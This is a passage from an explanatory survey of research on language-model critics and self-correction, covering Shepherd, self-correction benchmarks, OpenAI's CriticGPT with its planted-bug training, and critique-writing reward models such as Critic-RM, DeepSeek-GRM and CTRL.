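Wang, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) instead trained a separate critic, Shepherd, by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 examples of feedback. Most of the examples came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and from 16 Reddit forums. The researchers treated each post as a question, a comment on it as an answer, and a reply to that comment as a critique.

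Forum replies include jokes, follow-up questions and mistaken objections, so the researchers filtered them. They searched for phrases such as "disagree" and for cases where someone edited an answer after receiving a critique. If a reply alleged an error, they kept it only if it had more votes than the answer. They added 1,317 critiques, costing $8 each, from experts who could see the correct answer while looking for faults.

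On 352 test examples, GPT-4 rated Shepherd's critiques above those from ChatGPT 56% of the time, while human judges split almost evenly. Shepherd also beat SelFee, a model of the same size trained on 178,000 examples generated with ChatGPT, in 53% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and about 60% of those judged by people.

Shepherd gave more suggestions that were very useful than ChatGPT did, but it also misjudged more often whether an answer was correct. It could give bad advice even when its judgment was right. For example, it rightly rejected an answer that said some frogs eat fruit and vegetables, but then suggested a correction that said some species live mainly on plants. The evaluation measured the quality of the critiques and did not test whether they helped a model write better answers.

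### Links to the 2022 summary study

All three papers cite OpenAI's study, but they differ in how closely they relate their own work to it. Bai and colleagues describe its methods as very similar to their supervised stage. They also share the study's purpose and cite the 2018 proposals for amplification and debate. But they don't say they took the procedure from OpenAI, and they list the study alongside other work on self-critique and language feedback, some of it from 2021.

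Madaan and colleagues introduce Self-Refine by citing research on how people redraft their own writing. They mention OpenAI's study as one of several that trained models to revise, but name a different 2022 paper, by Welleck and co-authors, as the closest to theirs. Welleck and co-authors trained a separate model to correct answers without writing feedback. Wang and colleagues summarize OpenAI's results and, like OpenAI, trained a critic on human-written critiques, but their stated aim was to refine models' outputs rather than to help raters.

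The citations show that all three teams knew of the study. Based on those citations, direct influence is most plausible for Constitutional AI, while Self-Refine appears to have grown mainly out of separate research on revision.

### When a second look lowers accuracy

By late 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois doubted that models could correct their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. Some earlier studies had stopped this process as soon as the model's answer matched the reference answer. Huang and colleagues tested models with and without this stopping rule.

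| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised twice, no outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each set, so its two-point drop in accuracy on the common-sense set amounts to four questions. But GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 also lost accuracy, and rewording the request for feedback didn't prevent the drop.

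The gains in the middle column don't require much skill at criticism. The common-sense questions have five options, so someone who learns that an answer is wrong and then guesses at random among the other four has an even chance of finding the right one within two more tries. Guessing this way would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved.

What matters is the balance between answers that revision repairs and answers that it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this as:

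change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Here a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and h is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On grade-school math, Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4%, corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right ones wrong, which raised its accuracy by about 25.5 points. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% would lose 13.7 points, because it has far more right answers to get wrong.

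Stopping revision when the answer matches the reference reduces h to zero. Tests and tools can come close to this while also giving the model new information. If software runs the faulty remove_negatives function on [-1, -2, 3] and reports that it returned [-2, 3], the model learns both that the code is wrong and where to look. If the test passes, the model can leave the function alone. This protection depends on the quality of the test, since the same faulty function passes on [4, -1, 5]. A calculator or search engine can also supply outside evidence.

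Huang and colleagues also questioned how earlier studies had measured success. In Self-Refine's task of writing a sentence with up to 30 concepts, the first prompt hadn't clearly told the model to use all of them, whereas the feedback pointed out which were missing. With a clearer first prompt, a single answer included 81.8% of the concepts, and revision reduced this to 75.1%. They also argued that comparisons should account for how many responses each method uses. When several copies of a model criticized each other's math answers, nine responses gave 83.0% accuracy, but a majority vote among nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

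"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" (2023) limits its conclusion to reasoning, and suggests that revision may work for safety or style because models can judge those better. This would explain why Constitutional AI succeeded despite poor critiques, since a model can recognize advice on shoplifting as harmful more easily than it can find a wrong step in its own reasoning.

### Self-correction in 2025 and 2026

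Results have been more varied with newer models. Zhang tested 29 models with downloadable weights and found that unaided revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a reading test, but in only 10 of 28 on grade-school math and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. In some cases, accuracy rose by more than 25 points.

How easily a model can check an answer seems to explain part of this variation. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found the most consistent gains on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Revision turned a correct answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of these puzzles, compared with up to 13.25% of questions on harder reasoning and knowledge tests. The researchers compared revision with a single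 answer, not with several answers produced using the same amount of computation, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

Many recent models also check their work before giving a final answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models wrote on math problems after first reaching an answer. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and together they added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Yet fine-tuning smaller models on examples with more reflection raised their accuracy by about four points. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers rather than better self-correction.

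The clearest departure from the 2023 results came from longer procedures with strict checking. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model write a proof, list its errors and gaps, review that list for false alarms, and revise. They accepted a proof only after it passed five checks in a row. Without tools or reference answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When the same models chose the best of 32 attempts, they scored between 21% and 38%. Huang and Yang ran their procedure repeatedly and didn't give both methods equal computation, so the gap can't be credited to the critiques alone. Still, the results show that these models could find and repair serious errors without outside information.

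Developers have since built similar loops for research mathematics. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which generates, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, solved four of Paul Erdős's open problems without human help, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Some developers now use separate agents for proving and checking. *QED* (2026) reports that its designers chose this approach because a prover and a checker working in the same context fell into circular reasoning.

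Strong models still overlook errors in finished proofs. Liu describes a number theory paper in which three recent systems, including Claude Opus 5.5, found no errors over 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, in which one agent proposes possible errors and another checks whether they are real, found an error while running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu helped develop OSVerify and selected the case, so the case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that how developers organize the checking can matter as much as the strength of the model.

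## CriticGPT, 2024

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, name OpenAI's summary study as its closest predecessor. Unlike the summary critic, CriticGPT learned through reinforcement learning, and almost all the questions and answers it saw came from ChatGPT's training data. The people who worked with it came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers.

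The researchers chose code partly because judging it is less subjective than judging a summary, which makes it easier to tell whether a criticism is justified. They also chose it because many people already used language models to write code, and bugs in that code could do damage. They distinguished their work from research on self-correction because they aimed to help a person judge answers, and they expected better judgments to lead to a better generator later.

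CriticGPT receives a question and an answer and writes a review, which is a list of critiques, each attached to a passage it quotes from the code. (The paper calls the whole list a critique.) In one example, a user wants a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that this is insecure because an attacker could use a directory with a similar name. A file in /safedir2, for instance, would pass the check. The researchers noted that CriticGPT overstated its other complaints about the same code, including one that the function opens files only for reading.

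### Training on planted bugs

The training follows the steps of ordinary RLHF, with reviews in place of answers. The main addition comes at the start, where contractors deliberately break the code:

1. A contractor takes code from ChatGPT and edits it to introduce a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it while checking someone else's work.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code. If the critic finds the bug every time in three attempts, the contractor should make the bug harder to spot.
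3. Models write three reviews of the altered code. The contractor ranks these along with a fourth review, made from the contractor's own description of the bug.
4. The researchers fit a reward model to the rankings.
5. They train the critic against this reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the model can move in a single update.

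The paper illustrates the first step with a function that should return a list of n separate empty lists. The original code builds each list separately. The contractor replaces it with this:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The new version runs without an error and looks tidier, but it repeats a single list n times. If a program later adds an item to one of the lists, the item appears in all of them.

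When ranking reviews, contractors also rated each one from 1 to 7 on whether it named the planted bug, whether it missed any other clear and severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a made-up problem. The reward model learned from the overall rankings. Contractors tended to rate their own descriptions more generously than other people did, though they occasionally admitted that a model's review was better.

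The rule about fooling a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler, even though OpenAI didn't enforce it strictly. The company updated the contractors' critic twice while collecting data, so many of the bugs had to get past ChatGPT and many others an early version of CriticGPT.

The researchers kept the rest of CriticGPT's training process close to ChatGPT's to see how much the new training data mattered. Both models started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of the network, and CriticGPT then received less training than ChatGPT did.

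### Why planted bugs give better comparisons

If OpenAI had asked contractors to compare reviews of ChatGPT's unmodified code, the critic would have learned little from the many samples with no serious bug. When the code did have a bug, contractors might not have known about it, so a review that missed it could have looked as good as one that found it, and an obscure but correct complaint could have looked wrong. Style would then have had more influence on which review they preferred.

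A contractor who planted the bug knows at least one important problem that a review should catch. Someone who has just put a shared list into n_lists knows that a review explaining the shared list is better than one complaining that the function's name is vague. The contractor still has to judge the rest of the review.

McAleese and colleagues measured how often contractors agreed with each other. The contractors agreed much more on whether a review named a known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. When they chose the better of two reviews, they often disagreed about ordinary ChatGPT code that had received low ratings. They agreed significantly more when the code contained a planted bug and they could read its description.

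The researchers also trained critics without planted bugs. These did far worse, both on planted bugs and on mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own. The researchers suspected that inconsistent rankings had produced a poor reward model. This evidence is weaker than the paper's other results because GPT-4 did the judging instead of people, and the researchers tried only one training budget. The paper describes altered code as the large majority of the training data, but its figures for total and average question length imply a more even split, with about 7,300 altered examples and 5,700 unaltered ones.

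Planted bugs also have a drawback, since people don't make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. The critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The researchers suggested training models to plant the bugs instead. Leike, a co-author of both OpenAI studies, had already proposed this in his interview with Filan.

A critic might also learn to recognize traces of a contractor's editing without understanding the bug. To check for this, the researchers trained separate models to tell altered code from good code. Small models struggled, so the edits at least left no obvious clue.

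The researchers also used this test to revisit the gap between detecting a flaw and naming it, which Saunders and colleagues had found in summaries. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these detecting models was most confidently wrong, critics still named the planted bug that the detector had missed about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a detector was not a good enough way to find out what a model knows, and left the question to later work.

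### Force Sampling Beam Search

A critic that reports more problems is more likely to mention the real bug, but also to raise false alarms. To adjust this balance without training a new critic each time, McAleese and colleagues developed Force Sampling Beam Search, which generates many reviews of the same code and picks one.

The procedure begins by inserting the marker that opens a quotation. This forces the critic to quote a passage from the code and comment on it. The critic writes four different reviews from this starting point, and the reward model scores them. The two best go through to the next round, where the software inserts the marker again at the end of each, and the critic writes four continuations of both. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 reviews. The software then chooses the one with the highest value of:

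score = reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

The reward model has learned to give lower scores to reviews that contractors would dislike, including those with too many nitpicks. The length modifier counteracts this by adding a fixed bonus for every passage the review highlights. The higher the modifier, the more doubtful an extra critique can be and still raise the review's total score.

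Suppose the critic has written three reviews of the faulty remove_negatives function, which misses the second of two neighboring negative numbers. The scores here are invented.

- Review A highlights one passage and names the bug. Its reward-model score is 2.0.
- Review B highlights two. It adds, correctly, that the function changes the caller's original list. Its reward-model score is 1.8.
- Review C highlights four. It adds that the variable name n is vague, and that the function crashes on an empty list, which is false. Its reward-model score is 0.9.

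| Length modifier | Review A | Review B | Review C | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | A |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | B |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 | C |

The critic and its reward model are the same in every row. Raising the modifier from 0.1 to 0.3 adds a useful critique, and raising it to 0.6 adds a nitpick and a false alarm.

The researchers tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlighted passages per review. Unless otherwise noted, their CriticGPT results use the setting that averages four. They also ran the search on ChatGPT with the same reward model. ChatGPT's reviews became more comprehensive, but it didn't avoid false alarms as well as CriticGPT.

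### Results on planted and natural bugs

The researchers tested critics on two sets of code, one with planted bugs that they had held back from training and one with natural bugs, which were mistakes by ChatGPT that a rater had already noticed and marked down during ordinary training. For both sets, the contractors who compared reviews could read a description of the known bug but didn't know who or what had written each review.

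| | Planted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the mistake | A contractor | ChatGPT |
| Difficulty for people | Harder to spot | Easier; a person had already spotted each one |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| Similarity to the critic's training data | Close | Less close |
| How often contractors preferred CriticGPT's review to a person's | Over 80% | 63% |

The human reviewers reported a median of five years of Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more planted bugs than they did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the reviewers writing less, and to a lesser extent to unfamiliar Python libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They wrote that it was surely possible to find people who would do better than the models.

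The result on natural bugs is more relevant to the mistakes raters actually face. The exact figure is 62.8%, with a 69% confidence interval from 60.5% to 65.1%. A more conventional 95% interval would run from about 58% to 67%, still clearly above an even split. But a person had caught every natural bug in the set without help, so the result doesn't show how well CriticGPT finds natural bugs that raters miss, which matter most for RLHF.

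To measure how much the special training contributed relative to model size, the researchers trained critics of several sizes, the smallest with about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and compared them with ChatGPT-style models of the same sizes. Larger models of both kinds missed fewer planted bugs. Extending the trend for the ChatGPT-style models, the researchers estimated that matching the GPT-4-sized critic through scale alone would take about 30 times as much pretraining compute. They called this extrapolation naive, and it applies to the critic without the search procedure.

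The figure of 30 also depends on the test set, since the critic had trained on bugs of this kind. On natural bugs, the critic without the search procedure could be less comprehensive than the production version of ChatGPT. Training had led it to make fewer complaints, which were more often right. The production model had also received much more training, so the researchers compared the critic with a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar length of time. Against that model, the critic was more comprehensive and raised fewer false alarms, even on natural bugs. Training on the critique data therefore did help with natural bugs, though probably less than a thirtyfold increase in compute would suggest.

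### People, critics and teams

Contractors also wrote reviews with CriticGPT's help. They started with CriticGPT's review and could keep, edit or delete its critiques and add others. They often kept critiques unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones.

With this help, people wrote much more comprehensive reviews than without it on both test sets. These reviews were not more comprehensive than the ones CriticGPT wrote by itself. People working alone had by far the fewest nitpicks and made-up problems, followed by teams of a person and CriticGPT, then CriticGPT alone, then ChatGPT.

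The person's main contribution was therefore to remove bad critiques. CriticGPT can raise fewer false alarms if the length modifier is set lower, but it then finds fewer bugs. On natural bugs, the teams achieved a better combination of comprehensiveness and accuracy than CriticGPT did at any tested setting. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites CriticGPT as a case in which the AI outperformed individual people but couldn't help the team do better than the AI alone. That is right about comprehensiveness, but it leaves out that the teams raised fewer false alarms.

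The researchers described the absolute rate of false alarms as still quite high. For one answer about encryption, at least one of CriticGPT's critiques described a bug that didn't exist. The answers were also short. The altered ones averaged about 400 tokens, or fragments of text, and none required the critic to look through several files.

### Outperforming others "60% of the time"

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, opens with the claim that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This can easily be read as a claim about how accurately people rate code. The Decoder's news report, *CriticGPT*, gave it roughly that meaning, writing that people could provide better assessments in 60% of cases.

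One contractor reviewed some code with CriticGPT's help, another reviewed the same code without it, and a third decided which review was better. On natural bugs, the third contractor preferred the assisted review 60.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the help had made no difference.

A better review doesn't necessarily lead to a better rating. Two people might notice the same bug and give the code the same low score, although one explains the bug more fully. The fuller explanation would win the comparison, but it wouldn't improve a reward model trained on their ratings.

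CriticGPT's unedited reviews beat unassisted people's reviews 62.8% of the time on the same test set. The difference from 60.4% is within the margin of error, and the researchers didn't report directly comparing the two kinds of review. Still, there is no sign that contractors preferred a review because a person had worked on it.

According to the announcement, contractors also preferred CriticGPT's reviews to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases on natural bugs. The paper's headline result, also given as 63% in the abstract, is how often they preferred model-written reviews to human ones on such bugs. The two results are easy to confuse because they are almost identical.

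McAleese and colleagues ran one experiment on whether critiques help people pick the right answer. They collected difficult problems from programming competitions and, for each, one solution that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct, without running the code. Some could read a model's critiques of both solutions.

Raters in RLHF choose between two answers, and in the only direct test of that choice, the critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that they had given the critic too little computation. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions whose faults were hard to see, but sampled the critic only once per solution. They also used an early critic without the search procedure. A stronger setup might have worked, and the problems were harder than those raters usually see. Saunders and colleagues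 had run into similar trouble with summaries.

### The audit of "flawless" training data

The researchers then looked for errors that a rater had missed. They had CriticGPT review a large number of ChatGPT's training examples that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these examples had nothing to do with code, so they were unlike anything in CriticGPT's special training. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially.

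For comparison, the researchers had second contractors rate "flawless" answers without any critiques. They gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

The 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that people find four times as many errors with a critic. A critic could produce this difference just by flagging the right answers, even if its written comments were useless to people.

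The paper doesn't report how many answers the critic flagged, so it's unclear how many more errors it found, if any. Suppose it flagged 250 answers out of 1,000. People would have marked down 24% of those, or 60 answers. Second raters who reviewed all 1,000 without critiques would have marked down 6%, which is also 60. The critic would then have saved a great deal of work without finding more errors. If it had flagged 500, people would have marked down 120, twice as many as without it.

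The critiques may also have changed people's judgments, for better or worse. Someone who has just read a confident complaint might lower a rating that was correct. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed people to rate the same flagged answers with and without the critiques, and experts to determine which answers were really flawed.

The audit shows that a critic can be a useful filter. People agreed with hundreds of its complaints about supposedly perfect data, including on tasks it hadn't trained for. The researchers could also catch more problems, with fewer false alarms, by first checking the answers whose critiques had the highest reward-model scores. A company could use a critic this way to decide which ratings to recheck, without showing critiques to every rater.

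### The missing experiment

The purpose of helping raters find bugs was to train a better code generator. The researchers wrote that an ideal evaluation would train one generator on ratings from people who had seen critiques and another on ratings from people who hadn't, then compare the code the two generators write. They considered this too expensive and instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better generator.

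The experiment would train two generators from the same starting model, using ratings from two groups of similarly skilled raters who judge answers to the same prompts. Only one group would see critiques. The developer would fit a reward model to each group's ratings, train one generator against each reward model, and run the resulting code through tests that neither generator had seen. A third group could rate without critiques but with extra time that costs as much as the critic. Without that group, a gain might only show that spending more on ratings is worthwhile.

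Better bug detection may not carry over, because raters' scattered mistakes partly average out, while a critic can make mistakes more uniform. The researchers gave this as a reason their assumption might be false, noting that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

One of CriticGPT's published examples suggests what such a bias could look like. Its critique of a short encryption function said the code didn't handle errors when text couldn't be encoded. If hundreds of raters accepted similar criticisms, the reward model could learn to favor code full of unnecessary checks. The generator would then produce more of it, even though each criticism had seemed reasonable to the rater who read it.

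The best setting for the length modifier is unknown for the same reason. A rater might do better with a long list of possible bugs or with two reliable ones. The researchers wrote that finding out would be prohibitively expensive because it would require collecting separate ratings and training a separate model for every setting. They also didn't release their dataset, which came from the production version of ChatGPT, so researchers elsewhere couldn't run the experiment on the same material.

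No published study appears to have made this comparison since. The closest is probably a test of reward models by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They had the same people choose the better of two answers under three conditions, then trained a reward model on each set of choices. The starting reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What annotators had besides the conversation and two answers | Reward model's score |
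|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.4 |
| A model's notes on the task, including what a good answer should do | 72.1 |
| The full set of rules and tools, including web search, AI assistants and a way to run code | 74.2 |

The annotators worked on a different set of answers in each condition. Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had scored within 0.6 points of each other, so the gap between 71.4 and 72.1 could largely come from differences between the sets. The score of 74.2 is harder to explain that way, and is decent evidence that helping human annotators can improve a reward model, which was only an assumption in the CriticGPT study.

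However, the help included much more than critiques. Running a program shows whether it works, while a critic's opinion still has to be checked by the annotator. None of the assistants was trained specifically as a critic. A reward model's benchmark score also only imperfectly predicts the quality of a generator trained with it. Liu and colleagues themselves found that gains on one popular benchmark often failed to appear on others.

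Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind give some support to the worry about new biases. They had people check whether sentences from the company's Gemini models were accurate, and compared ten kinds of AI help. Their AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted people. People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, so the researchers used human ratings for those and the AI's ratings for the rest.

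This combination was right 89.3% of the time when people had no help, and 91.3% when they could see search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its opinion. Showing them the AI's explanations, verdicts and confidence made them rely on it too much. As people gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made their ratings worse.

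A critique combines a claim that something is wrong with an argument for that claim, so it resembles an explanation with a verdict more than plain evidence. CriticGPT's critiques may be safer than a general verdict on accuracy, because a contractor can often check a specific claim about a line of code. But the results suggest that the form of the help matters, and that a benefit measured among new raters may not last. Jain and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the ratings, so their results don't show how training on those ratings would affect a generator.

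Experiments that train generators have usually not relied on human raters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, uses AI feedback instead of human judgments and reports gains in generator accuracy. Such results can't show how training on ratings from assisted humans would affect a generator.

### OpenAI's plan for its raters

OpenAI intended to use CriticGPT in developing a commercial product as well as in research. In the June 2024 announcement, it wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT-like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline", so that the people who rate ChatGPT's answers would have AI assistance. It also planned to scale the work up and put it into practice. OpenAI did not say in the announcement that any released model had already been trained on such ratings.

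No later OpenAI publication appears to confirm that the company carried out the plan. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) made the most relevant comment in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which describes the automatic code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's programming system. They wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Trębacz had helped develop CriticGPT and co-wrote the 2024 announcement.

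That remark is about reviewing code for programmers, who work with whole projects rather than short answers, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's raters ever used CriticGPT or a successor. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz mentioned that code review could supply extra training signals, but didn't discuss critics for paid raters. OpenAI may have dropped the idea, or it may have adopted such critics without announcing it, since companies rarely publish details of how they collect ratings.

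## Critics become reward models, 2024 to 2026

Human raters who read CriticGPT's critiques still decide how good the answer is. In May 2024, a month before OpenAI announced CriticGPT, *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* described giving a model's critiques to a reward model instead of a human rater. Researchers soon trained reward models to write their own critiques, and by 2025 they were rewarding critic models for how much their critiques helped another model. People still supplied much of the data, but most of these systems didn't need anyone to read the critiques.

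### Writing a critique before giving a score

An ordinary reward model, such as the one OpenAI used to train CriticGPT, has to judge an answer in a single pass through its network, without writing anything down. To give the faulty remove_negatives function a low score, it would have to detect the skipped number while computing that score. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, had the model write a critique first:

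- Ordinary reward model: score = r(prompt, answer)
- Critique first: the model writes a critique c, then score = r(prompt, answer, c)

If the critique notes that the function turns [-1, -2, 3] into [-2, 3], the model can use that sentence when it computes the score.

RewardBench, a common test of reward models, measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Ankner and colleagues found that writing critiques before scoring raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points for one with 70 billion. They also used the scores to choose the best of several answers to chat prompts, and the chosen answers won more comparisons.

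Poor critiques can make a reward model less accurate. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, a separate model wrote the critiques. A reward model based on LLaMA-7B ranked 54.5% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly without critiques and 75.0% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo. With critiques by the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat, its accuracy fell to 43.1%. A larger reward model was less sensitive to critique quality and gained about two points even from the weak critiques.

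### Critic-RM: critiques that match human labels

Good critiques usually came from people or from a stronger model, which is no help to a developer whose own model is the strongest available. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, proposed a way around this called Critic-RM. Working at Meta, they started from Llama 3.1 70B and a collection of answer pairs, most of which people had labeled with the better answer:

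1. The model writes 10 critiques of each answer, and gives the answer a score from 1 to 10 with each critique.
2. Software averages the scores and discards the pair unless the preferred answer has the higher average.
3. The same model ranks the remaining critiques and keeps the best two. In another version, it merges them into summaries.
4. The researchers train the model to write these critiques and to predict which answer people preferred.

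The last step minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = λ × critique loss + (1 − λ) × preference loss

The weight λ stays at 1 for the first of two passes through the data, so the model initially learns only to write critiques. The weight then falls to 0.1 by the end of the second pass. The researchers chose this order because reward models quickly overfit to preference labels, whereas critique writing benefits from longer training. Reversing the order made the results worse.

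They also rebuilt the earlier methods with the same starting model and the same preference data:

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number only | 86.4% |
| Number, with another model's critique as input | 87.3% |
| Critique-out-Loud | 87.6% |
| Critic-RM with ranked critiques | 90.5% |
| Critic-RM, averaging the scores from 32 critiques | 91.0% |

Critic-RM trained on a tenth of the labels did better than the number-only model trained on all of them. But a reward model can be good without writing critiques. Nemotron's reward model, which returns only a number, scored 92.0%, though it has 340 billion parameters and was trained on different data.

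OpenAI's critics were supposed to correct raters, but in Critic-RM the rater's label determines which critiques the model learns from. Suppose a hurried rater prefers the faulty remove_negatives function, and the model's critiques correctly point out the bug. The faulty function then gets the lower average score, which contradicts the rater's label, so the software discards the pair. Because the filter can't distinguish a bad label from bad critiques, it removes the correct critiques from the training data along with the rater's mistake.

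Yu and colleagues cite both of OpenAI's critic studies but place their work in a different line of research. They describe CriticGPT as an extension of "LLM-as-a-judge", the practice of prompting a language model to grade answers. They state that they aimed to make the reward model more accurate, rather than to better inform a rater.

### DeepSeek's generalist reward models

Critique-out-Loud and Critic-RM write a critique, then produce a score with a separate output layer. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and Tsinghua University instead had the model write the score as part of the text. They wanted rewards for general requests, which have no answer key or software test.

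The model DeepSeek-GRM reads a prompt with one or more answers. It first writes principles for judging the answers, such as technical accuracy with a weight of 30%, then criticizes each answer and gives it a score from 1 to 10. The principles resemble the constitution in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, except that DeepSeek-GRM writes new ones for each prompt.

In a preliminary test, principles helped only if they were good. Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs rose from 59.1% to 64.0% when it used its own principles, and to 68.0% when it used principles that had already led GPT-4o to correct verdicts. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles.

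Liu and colleagues therefore trained the model to write better principles and critiques. They first fine-tuned it on examples that ended in the right verdict, then used reinforcement learning. The model receives a reward of 1 if it gives the highest score to the answer that the dataset labels as best, and −1 otherwise. The principles and critiques affect the reward only through the verdict.

Because the model writes different principles each time, sampling it repeatedly gives several opinions. In the paper's illustration, four samples score two answers as follows:

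| Sample | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 17 | 25 |

Answer 2 wins, although one sample favored Answer 1. A second reward model can also estimate which critiques are sound, so that only the better half count. In this example, it keeps critiques A and C, and the totals become 5 and 13.

The researchers compared reward models built on Gemma-2-27B with compatible training data. Averaged over four sets of tests, DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.9, Critique-out-Loud 68.7 and a model that outputs only a number 68.6. With 32 samples and the second reward model, DeepSeek-GRM reached 72.8. Sampling Critique-out-Loud eight times instead of once added only 0.3 points, because its score hardly varied even when the critique changed a lot. This suggests the score depended only loosely on the content of the critique.

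On the set of tests with verifiably correct answers, the number-only model scored 66.7, while a single run of DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8. Using 32 samples and the second reward model raised DeepSeek-GRM's score only to 63.2. Oversight researchers chose code for CriticGPT because critiques of code are easy to verify, but writing a critique doesn't necessarily help a reward model most on such tasks.

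Liu and colleagues wrote that their approach "does not aim to diminish human oversight" and recommended keeping people involved. They described it as a proxy that could extend human oversight to more cases. Their experiments measured agreement with existing labels and did not test whether people found the critiques useful. They did not use the model to train a generator, which they left for future work.

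### CTRL: rewarding critiques that lead to a fix

A critique is harder to grade than a verdict, which can be compared with a label. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, a method that grades the result of a critique instead of the critique itself. It rewards the critic when another model uses its critique to write a working program. *RL4F* (2023) had trained a critic in a similar way, with GPT-3 making the revisions and the reward depending on the final task.

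Xie and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, used Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion parameters, as both the generator and the starting point for the critic. Training the critic takes four steps:

1. The generator writes a program for a competition problem.
2. The critic writes an analysis of the program, suggestions for improving it, and a verdict of correct or incorrect. Its instructions forbid it to write the solution itself.
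3. The generator revises the program using the critique.
4. Software runs the revised program on the problem's tests.

The critic's reward depends only on the last step:

R = 1 if the revised program passes every test, and 0 otherwise

Training adjusts the critic to raise the average value of R while the generator stays fixed. The same program can lead to a good or a bad revision depending on the critique, so the critic writes eight critiques of each program and the algorithm compares their results:

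advantage of a critique = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

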